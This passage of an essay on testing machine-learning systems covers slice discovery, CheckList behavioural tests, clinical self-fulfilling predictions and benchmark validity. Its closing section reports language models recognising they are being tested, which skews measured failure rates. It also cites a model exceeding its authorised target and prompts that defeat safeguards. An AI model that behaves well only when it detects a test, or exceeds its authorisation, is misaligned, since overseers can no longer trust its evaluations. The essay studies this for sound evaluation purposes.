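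This search found about 500 failing slices for CLIP, too many to review by hand. It also brings back the problem of multiple testing, because a slice may contain as few as ten images. If a model is right on 90% of all images, about 70 of every 1,000 ten-image slices with no real weakness will have an accuracy of 70% or less by chance. Readable names make such slices easier to interpret, but not more likely to be real failures. HiBug2 can also suggest failing slices that are absent from the test data, which a search of that data could not find. Accuracy dropped by up to 64.6% on some of these.

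Knowing where a model will be used can also help determine how to alter the test images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, which prompts the user for this information. For a melanoma classifier that would receive smartphone photographs from rural clinics, it selected tests that varied lighting, zoom and image compression, and measured sensitivity instead of plain accuracy. Modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47.

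According to the language model's summary in ModelAuditor, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical lighting. At a sensitivity of 0.47, it would miss more than half, so the summary understated the danger. On images from other hospitals, the classifier's AUROC was more than 15% lower. These images had the expected faults, such as uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, but they differed from the training images in several ways at once, so the decline does not show that each suspected cause contributed to it.

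*CASPER* describes a way to find and name slices without a prepared list of topics, in text tasks such as summarising documents or writing code. Developers can then check the same slices each time they change the system.

### Testing suspicions on separate data

A language model that has seen a classifier's errors can easily suggest a pattern that fits them by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) therefore requires that any errors used to suggest a pattern come from different cases than those used to test it. SMART shows the language model a summary of errors in the training data, but its description is unclear about whether the later check uses different cases. The description says the check uses training data in one place and validation data in another.

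Their method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. On one part of the data, it measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels to create "decoys", which show how large a difference can arise by chance. For a threshold τ, the estimated share of false discoveries is

(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

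L is the number of properties and K the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of properties and decoys whose difference is at least τ. For example, if 5 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass the threshold, the estimate is 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of at most 10%. It reports a property only if the remaining data show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

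A test of JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, used 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables. The error rate was 65% for questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern, and also that the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in the tables. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties for one or the 41 for the other, although SliceLine reported groups with high error rates in both.

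These empty results are inconclusive because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. The decoys did not help much. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same 10% limit and final check, confirmed the same patterns and raised fewer false alarms in simulations. The more useful lesson for context-aware testing is to keep the two sets of cases apart.

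*KAISEN* lists three explanations for an audit that finds nothing: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the groups were too small. The result looks the same in each case. An audit that tests only a few suspected features is more likely to have looked at the wrong ones.

### Failures that nobody expects

Testers often cannot say in advance which groups matter, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes in presenting an automated search for differences between language models. For example, Bissoto and colleagues noticed the pacemaker group in chest X-rays only after an algorithm had grouped the images, though a cardiologist might have suggested it earlier.

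The value of a short list therefore depends on how likely it is to include the real failure. Take the earlier example of a slice of 200 patients on which a model's accuracy is 82%, compared with 90% overall. Suppose one tester checks 20 suspicions, another searches 1,000 slices that include the failing one, and a third does both, allowing half of the 5% false-alarm rate for each. With Bonferroni corrections, the chances of detecting the failure are approximately:

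| Strategy | Failure is on the list | Failure is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| List of 20 suspicions | 72% | 0% |
| Search of 1,000 slices | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 66% | 36% |

The list beats the search if it has more than a 57% chance of including the failure. But combining them is better than using either alone when that chance is between about 15% and 87%. Few testers could claim that their chance is outside this range, so the combination is usually the safer choice. The advantage of a list also shrinks as the slice grows. With 480 patients in the slice, a list would need at least a 93% chance of including the failure to beat the full search.

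SMART and LADDER partly combine knowledge with search, because both show a language model evidence of the classifier's errors before it suggests any groups. Neither then searches the slices that the language model did not suggest. A hospital could add this step with little extra work. It would ask its doctors and a language model for groups where the classifier might do badly, test those first, and then run an ordinary slice search with the rest of its false-alarm allowance.

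A tester may also want to choose the next cases based on the results so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) allows this by testing the single claim that the model performs acceptably on every subgroup above a minimum size. The test remains valid if the tester adapts the sampling along the way or stops early. It does not have to identify the worst subgroup, so the hospital could learn that its model fails some sizeable group of patients without learning which one.

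## Tests written from required behaviour

SMART and similar methods use knowledge of the problem to choose which sampled cases to examine. A tester can also write new cases. Suppose the hospital requires its readmission model to give two patients the same risk if their records differ only in the spelling of a street name. An engineer can check this by changing the spelling in any record and comparing the two scores. This is a behavioural test, which is a case written to check a stated requirement on the model's output instead of sampled from a population. Its result would not count under the evidence reading, which accepts only sampled test data.

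Software engineers have long tested programs by choosing an input, stating what the program must do with it, and checking the output without looking at the code.

### CheckList's grid and three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach to language processing with CheckList, a procedure and free software tool in which the tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that the task requires. The suggested rows include vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test, shown here for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

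- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple cases with a known answer. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", all of which should count as negative. Five negations, four verbs and ten things give 200 sentences.
- **Invariance tests** change something that should not matter. If a tweet asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should leave the sentiment the same.
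- **Directional expectation tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. CheckList ignores changes in the score of up to 0.1.

Google's product failed 76.4% of the negation cases, 20.8% of the location cases and 34.6% of the cases with an added insult.

### What CheckList found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment products from three companies and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned the task from film reviews. These systems are long out of date, but the failure rates show what written tests can reveal:

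| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Changed location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

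BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the cases in the last row. So its high score on sampled negations did not show that it could handle this simple form.

Some failures reveal a mismatch between the test and the model's training. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences after training on data with only positive and negative labels. Passing a test can also be weak evidence that a model behaves well. The commercial products all treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, and the researchers warn that this does not make the products fair.

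Written cases also let a tester change one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, and wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. For secretaries the pattern was reversed, with errors 4.0% of the time when the secretary was a woman and 60.5% when the secretary was a man. The sentences had the same structure, so the differences must come from the names and the jobs. Ordinary test data rarely contain such closely matched cases.

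The researchers also studied whether CheckList helps other people find faults. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's product thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20. They found many unknown faults in a product that they and their customers had already tested extensively. In a second study, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The averages per person were:

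| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. With templates, people wrote about 40 times as many cases per test but found, on average, less than one extra fault each. With only six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

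### Contrast sets and metamorphic relations

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. An expert starts with a test example and edits it just enough to change the answer. For instance, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in the second question makes them different. A model that only counts shared words may get the first pair right and the second wrong. Testers usually give credit only if the model gets the whole set right. A model that is right on 90% of single examples, with independent errors, would get every example in a set of four right only about 66% of the time.

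Contrast sets require an expert to label every version. A metamorphic relation needs no labels, because it states how the outputs for related inputs must be related to each other. For a model f, a change T to the input and a relation R between outputs, the requirement is that

R(f(x), f(T(x))) holds for every input x

Nobody knows a patient's true risk of returning, but the hospital can require that adding an earlier emergency admission never lowers the predicted risk. CheckList's invariance and directional tests check requirements like this one. Symmetry is another such requirement. If one question duplicates a second, the second also duplicates the first, so a model's answer should not depend on their order. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the order of the questions, BERT changed its answer for 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa for 2.2%.

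An invariance test also gives a minimum error rate without labels. If two answers should be the same but differ, at least one is wrong, so when a share r of the pairs fail, at least r/2 of all the answers are wrong. Google's failure rate of 20.8% for changed locations means that at least 10.4% of its answers to the original and altered tweets were wrong, provided the changes did not affect the sentiment.

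However, a model that gives every patient the same score passes every invariance test. A test may also require a relation that is false. For example, it may require that an extra diagnosis never lowers a patient's predicted risk of returning, but the diagnosis could lower the actual risk if it entitles the patient to visits from a nurse.

### Test suites for language-model features

Many products now include a language model that writes free text, for which there may be many acceptable answers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from what could go wrong and derives tests from each risk. The main example is an assistant that answers questions about how to use clinical research software:

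| Risk | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Ask when a study visit may take place and check the answer for the right dates |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Ask for a diagnosis, which the assistant must refuse to give |
| Privacy and security | Put invented patient names in the documents and try to make the assistant reveal them |
| Bias | Compare answers to prompts that differ only in a patient's age, gender or ethnicity |
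| Instability under change | Rerun a fixed set of important tests after a change of model, prompt or documents |
| Adversarial misuse | Search for prompts that defeat the safeguards and save them as permanent tests |

The framework is only a proposal. Zhou reports no failure rates, prescribes no thresholds, and notes that it still needs evaluation across several organisations.

Automatic checks may be the weakest part. Zhou suggests searching answers for typical refusals and forbidden words. The answer "I can't give medical advice, but this sounds like pneumonia" would pass the refusal check, and would fail the forbidden-word check only if someone had listed "pneumonia". Zhou accepts that experts will have to judge borderline answers.

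### Checking for regressions after a change

A regression is a failure introduced by a change to a system. In ordinary software, one newly failing test usually indicates a fault. A new language model can solve more cases overall and still fail some that the old one solved, so *CASPER* compares versions slice by slice. Its researchers used 500 real software issues that an AI agent had to fix. A fix counted only if it passed the tests for that issue, which makes each issue a set of written requirements. They measured four changes:

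| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting a fix | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes each improved the average but made some slices worse. However, a slice counted as worse after a single extra failure, and the slices had only 5 to 19 issues. CASPER also forms slices so that the old version solves nearly all or nearly none of the issues in each. A slice with every issue solved can only stay the same or get worse. If each solved issue had a 3% chance of failing when developers reran the same system, a slice of ten solved issues would have a 26% chance of appearing to get worse. With 37 such slices, about ten would appear worse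 by chance, more than the seven found for the two Claude models. Running the unchanged system twice would show how large this effect is.

CASPER is meant to save testing time by running one to four issues from each slice, then ranking the slices by how likely performance on them is to have dropped. Its rankings were better than random order, the only alternative tested. But running four issues from each of 52 slices means running 208 of the 500 issues.

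### How often a failure occurs in use

A product that fails on every sentence of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" may still work well if customers rarely write such sentences. Wiesbrock (2026) argues more generally, in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, that testers can always find some input that a neural network gets wrong, so a single counterexample does not show that the system is defective. On this view, test cases must occur in the same proportions as in use.

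In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure if they had weighted their results for cats and dogs by each animal's share in Germany.

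Weighting reduces precision. The first tester's corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points because it relies heavily on only 100 dogs. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 animals would have a standard error of 0.9 points.

The same weighting can make CheckList's failure rates more useful. A developer can count how often a construction occurs in a random sample of customer reviews, without labelling their sentiment. If it occurs in 0.2% of reviews and the product fails every test of it, those errors lower accuracy by 0.2 points. This assumes the product does equally badly on real sentences of that kind, which needs at least a spot check. BERT's good results on sampled negations show how much real sentences can differ from those written for tests.

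### Operating conditions and coverage

To test a driverless train, the tester needs the frequencies of many conditions at once. Engineers call the conditions under which a system must work its operational design domain. Wiesbrock describes this domain by listing everything that may occur in it, such as types of track, signals and weather, and how common each one is. The tester also states how conditions depend on each other, for example that snow falls only when it is cold. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, and the tester draws test cases at random from this distribution.

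This differs from the usual aim of coverage, which is to include every important condition. Ten conditions with four possible values each give about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Such a set is good for finding failures, but its pass rate is a poor estimate of accuracy because rare combinations appear about as often as common ones. In Wiesbrock's view, neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, can point to systematic errors but cannot show that the system works in its intended setting. Similarly, a tester can fill every cell of CheckList's grid and still miss most of what customers write.

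With random test cases, testers can also calculate how many tests are enough. Measuring a failure rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,400 cases, by the sample-size formula given earlier for subgroups. But Wiesbrock also considers a requirement that a train fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300 million random cases with no failures. Wiesbrock recommends generating cases by simulation, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated scenes are.

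The evidence for the approach is limited. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, describe a preliminary experiment with a system that detects objects in photographs. Wiesbrock reports that using even rough probabilities worked much better than choosing combinations for coverage. The railway model is an exploratory prototype, and nobody has shown that its estimates match a train's performance on real tracks. It also assumes that the system is about equally likely to fail on every case within a combination, a condition that Wiesbrock admits is hard to achieve.

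### When a single failure matters

The objection about frequency is right for requirements such as "recognise negative reviews", where everyone expects some errors. Other requirements, such as never revealing one patient's name to another, are rules that a single failure breaks. A random sample is a poor way to look for such a failure. If an assistant leaks a name once in 100,000 conversations, a random test of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a leak, while a tester who deliberately asks for names may find one in an afternoon.

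Past frequency is also a poor guide to future frequency when people can cause the failure on purpose. A prompt that makes an assistant ignore its instructions may be absent from every earlier conversation and become common a day after someone publishes it.

Wiesbrock points out that every network makes some errors, so a strict rule about the network alone might exclude every model. Wiesbrock adds that developers cannot repair a single error in a neural network as they would in ordinary code. However, developers can often enforce a rule outside the network. A filter can block any answer that contains a listed patient's name. For duplicate questions, developers can run the model on the two questions in both orders and average the scores, which makes the result exactly symmetrical. One failed test is therefore useful to developers even if nobody knows how often the failure occurs, because it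 shows that they need such a safeguard. The hospital has to decide which of its requirements are rules, which is partly a value judgement.

### The cost of tests and the risk of overfitting

Writing, running and documenting tests takes hundreds of person-hours even in moderate-sized software projects, according to Hutchinson and colleagues. CheckList's users produced useful tests within hours, but checking a clinical assistant requires experts who know the right answers, and Zhou expects their time to be a bottleneck. Experts can also make mistakes. One example in the CheckList paper gives the expected sentiment of "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." as negative. This is probably a misprint, but a real test with this error would count right answers as failures.

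Zhou suggests saving effort by running the full set of tests after a change of model provider but only part of it after a minor change to the prompt. However, even a minor change may still need the full set. In CASPER, the new submission instructions mainly renamed a command and clarified when the agent should finish, yet the number of issues solved fell from 282 to 253.

A further problem is that software engineers usually see their tests and often write them, whereas machine learning developers are supposed to build models without using the test data. Hutchinson and colleagues think incentives could help reconcile the two practices. Researchers who compete for a high score may be tempted to cheat, but developers who live with a model's effects have reason to test it honestly.

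Developers can overfit by accident if they add every failed template to the training data, because the failure rate may fall to zero when the model has learned only the template. Microsoft's team already had its own tests for negation, yet its product failed every case with the negation at the end of the sentence.

Testers can write several templates for each requirement and hide some from the developers, to check that the model hasn't just learned the wording of the tests. If failures fall from 60% to 2% on the visible templates but only to 50% on the hidden ones, the model has mostly learned the wording. Similarly, when a saved attack stops working, the developers may have blocked only that prompt, so testers should also try new versions of it.

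## Testing the system in the conditions of its use

Held-out samples and written test cases both measure a model's outputs. But a patient's health depends on what doctors and nurses do with those outputs, and their actions can change the outcome the model predicts. An accurate score for the model can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in a hospital.

### Predictions that help to bring about their outcomes

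A prediction model can harm patients while remaining accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then stops treating patients with a poor prediction. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit.

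Suppose there are 500 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 70% for slow-growing ones. The model predicts survival for slow-growing tumours and death for fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
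| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy leads to 100 more deaths, but both metrics improve, so a centre that used accuracy to choose between the two policies would pick the new one. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns that where predictions affect outcomes, a model that maximises accuracy may lead to too much or too little care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved for a simple setting that the AUROC can't fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of survival and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. In their simulations, the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and harmful cases appeared without extreme treatment effects.

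A helpful model can also seem to get worse. Suppose the hospital's readmission model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and the flagged patients have a 40% risk of returning while the others have a 5% risk. If a nurse visits the flagged patients at home and their risk falls to 10%, the number of returning patients drops from 120 to 60. But precision also falls from 40% to 10% and the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.57, so a team that watched only these metrics might switch the model off.

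To interpret a change in AUROC, the hospital has to know whom it treated before and whom it treats now:

| Patients treated now | Patients treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

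This table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers suggest using it only to check models that hospitals installed without a proper trial.

Calibration is more informative. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% now do. The researchers proved that if a model changes who receives treatment and is calibrated both before and after its installation, the treatment must have had no effect on the patients whose care changed. Poor calibration after installation can therefore be a sign of success, as with the nurse's visits. The direction of the error shows whether patients did better or worse than predicted, but other changes at the hospital could also have caused the error.

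*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, treats this as a distribution shift that the model itself causes. Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases after an organisation starts to use a model with parameters θ. The loss that matters is then

E[L(y, f_θ(x))], with (x, y) drawn from D(θ)

A held-out test estimates the model's loss on cases from before it was in use. Hoeffding's inequality limits the likely error in that estimate, but a larger sample of old cases doesn't show how the model will change new ones. To learn that, the hospital needs evidence about the effects of treatment. This limitation is a strong objection to the evidence reading.

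The harm can grow when developers retrain a model on the results of its own use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse, which seems to confirm the prediction. Doctors may also fail to notice when better equipment would have made the treatment worthwhile. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, such predictions hinder learning even when they don't change the outcome. If a patient dies after doctors withhold life support, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have died anyway.

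*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This helps only partly, because doctors probably had some reason to expect those patients to do better than the others.

### Models that pick up what clinicians already suspect

Medical records reflect the effects of care even before a hospital installs a model. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues write that most prediction models are built from data that include patients who already received the treatment in question. For example, if frail patients have always had a nurse's visit, the records may show that few of them return to the hospital. If the hospital then stopped the visits because a model predicted low risk for these patients, it would raise their actual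 risk.

Records also reflect what clinicians were thinking. A nurse who is worried about a patient may order a blood test, and the order itself may raise a model's risk score before the result arrives. The model then appears to give an early warning, although the nurse was already concerned. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, in which a model uses information that was not yet available, because the order was already in the record when the model made its prediction. But the model may do worse if staff rely on it to notice patients nobody is worried about yet, or if another hospital orders tests differently.

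The main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study of 38,455 hospitalisations found 0.63. By then, hundreds of American hospitals were using the model. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the outside study also found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

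Another evaluation of an early version found an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47, no better than chance, for predictions made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment. An updated version did much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 overall and 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. We therefore can't assume that the updated version has the early version's weakness.

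Yang and colleagues caution that stopping earlier also changes which patients and predictions the evaluation covers, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians. They recommend that evaluators decide in advance when the model should be useful, choose a recorded event that marks the start of suspicion, and repeat the analysis with other plausible events. Even then, an unrecorded suspicion may have affected the earlier data.

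Good early warnings help only if staff respond to them well. If the hospital's model has a recall of 70% but nurses act on 60% of its correct alerts, they reach 42% of the patients who would return. Frequent false alarms can reduce the share of correct alerts that nurses act on. The opposite problem is automation bias, in which clinicians defer to the model even when their own judgement would have been right. Neither problem affects the model's held-out score.

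### The software and people around a language model

Companies that build products on language models add instructions, memory, search tools and a user interface. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of the resulting system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the surrounding software and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. In their example, two medical services use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One service passes each question straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two services, even though one is much more likely to catch a dangerous combination.

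The researchers had two trained coders score 16 benchmarks on how fully they measure eight properties that matter in use. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or stating uncertainty. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that follow a company's policies, got even partial credit for measuring users' control over how the model reaches its answer. Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test, since WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores only single responses.

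The audit shows that benchmarks omit these properties, but not that the omission matters. To test whether it does, the researchers gave three models four different sets of instructions, and coders who did not know which instructions applied rated the 180 transcripts. Each model was scored from 0 to 2 on how well it helped users check its answers. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the instructions told it to provide this help. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest with the plain chatbot instructions.

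A company therefore can't assume that instructions that work with one model will work with another, and has to test the combination. The experiment is less informative about context, because coders rated the transcripts and no real users tried to check the answers. With only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, it could also have missed small effects.

One objection is that companies already test their products in use, with A/B tests that show different versions to different users. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that these tests measure clicks, speed and completed tasks, which show whether a product meets the company's goals but not necessarily the users'. Another objection is that tests of the model alone are easier to repeat and compare. The researchers accept this, and propose testing different models with the same surrounding software and reporting the exact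 configuration with the results. This makes comparisons fair, but a company that uses other software still has to run its own test.

### Predictive validity

An agent, a language model that plans and acts through software tools, depends even more on its surroundings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes two ways for an agent to look up information about industrial equipment. A single search gave 50 to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. A series of searches reached about 90% but took around two minutes and processed 4.5 to 10 times as much text. A technician beside a stopped machine might reasonably choose the single search, while an engineer planning next year's maintenance might choose the series.

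The researchers propose judging benchmark rankings by their predictive validity, the correlation between the order of systems on a benchmark and their order on new tasks. They cite a contest among 149 teams that built agents for industrial maintenance. For the 20 teams in the planning part, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, and hidden scores were on average 11.3 points lower than public ones. For the 13 teams in the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.64 to 0.45, and the researchers treat this result as only suggestive. The 20 planning teams also had just eight different public scores between them, so the public ranking could not separate many of the teams.

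They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest holds back a random part of the benchmark. The next ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, changes names and dates, or adds irrelevant details. To rank a configuration c, they propose the score

PV(c) = α · (mean score) − β · (standard deviation of its rank across the tests) − γ · (interquartile range of its scores on single tasks)

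The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. The aim is to favour agents that do well consistently. However, the researchers have not set the weights α, β and γ. The last term also gives odd results if agents either pass or fail each task. The interquartile range is then 1 for any agent that passes between 25% and 75% of the tasks and 0 for any agent that passes more than 75%. An agent that improves from 74% to 76% would gain all of γ, while one that improves from 76% to 95% would gain nothing from this term.

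To their credit, Patel and colleagues say in advance what would refute their position, such as a correlation of 0.85 or more between rankings on the benchmark and on new tasks in at least two of the three tests. They have not yet run this study. Even if it succeeds, the new tasks will still be benchmark tasks, so showing that a ranking predicts success in a factory would require results from factories.

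### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Programming benchmarks show that the grading method matters. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, counts a proposed fix as correct if it passes automated tests. FrontierCode 2.0 instead grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the project's code.

Automated tests are cheap and give the same answer every time, but they check only what someone wrote them to check. A change can pass while duplicating existing code or altering something unrelated. A good change can fail because a test expects a particular error message that the issue never mentioned. Suppose two agents each propose 100 changes:

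| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Passes tests, maintainer would merge | 45 | 55 |
| Passes tests, maintainer would not merge | 30 | 10 |
| Fails tests, maintainer would merge | 2 | 8 |
| Fails tests, maintainer would not merge | 23 | 27 |
| Score from automated tests | 75% | 65% |
| Score from maintainers | 47% | 63% |

Agent E scores higher than agent F on automated tests, but a maintainer would accept clearly fewer of its changes. A software team that has to review every change would probably prefer agent F because it creates less work.

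The maintainer's standard is closer to real use but harder to apply, because maintainers disagree and their time is expensive. A language-model judge saves time but adds its own errors. Patel and colleagues describe a set of 30 industrial tasks on which agreement with a language-model judge was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts. Code that a maintainer accepts can still fail when customers run it. A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on every change and have maintainers review a random sample, including some changes that failed the tests.

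### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption has become doubtful for language models, because a test may contain clues that it is artificial, such as implausible names or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat. If a model's behaviour depends on those clues, the test measures behaviour that will not occur in use.

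In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, according to its system card (the developer's technical report on the model). In September 2026, Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research had found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

The effect on a test result is easy to calculate in principle. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, q_r its failure rate on those tests and q_u its failure rate on the others. The measured failure rate is

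q = r · q_r + (1 − r) · q_u

Suppose the model never fails a test it recognises, and real tasks resemble the tests it does not recognise. If it recognises 41% of the tests and the measured failure rate is 2%, the failure rate in use is 3.4%. If it recognises 95% of them and the measured rate is the same, the failure rate in use is 40%. Recognition does not bias the estimate if the model fails recognised and unrecognised tests at the same rate, so testers need to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as well as how often it does so.

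If testers could identify every test that the model recognised as a test, they could discard those results. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 0.3%, and discarding 41% of the tests would raise it only to 0.5%. But testers usually detect recognition from what the model writes, and a model may respond to a clue without mentioning it. The true value of r is then unknown, and a perfect score could mean either that the model is reliable or that it recognised every test.

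OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the result together with the findings on recognition and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic has also become less certain about its models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, citing incidents related to cybersecurity evaluations.

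One response is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from its products, which should contain fewer artificial clues. Developers can also remove suspected clues from a test and see whether the model behaves differently. Neither method proves that no clues remain, which makes it more important to observe the system in actual use.

### Silent trials and randomised trials

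A hospital can first run its model in a silent trial, where the model scores each patient at discharge but nobody is shown the score. Researchers later compare each score with what happened to the patient. This tests the model on current patients and on the live data feed, where some laboratory results arrive late and some fields are empty. It also shows how many alerts the staff would receive. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't become self-fulfilling.

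Because staff don't see the model's scores during a silent trial, it doesn't show how they would respond or whether patients would benefit. If a score correctly warns that a patient is in danger, withholding it protects the experiment but may harm the patient. The hospital should decide beforehand which warnings to pass on, even though each warning passed on makes the results harder to interpret.

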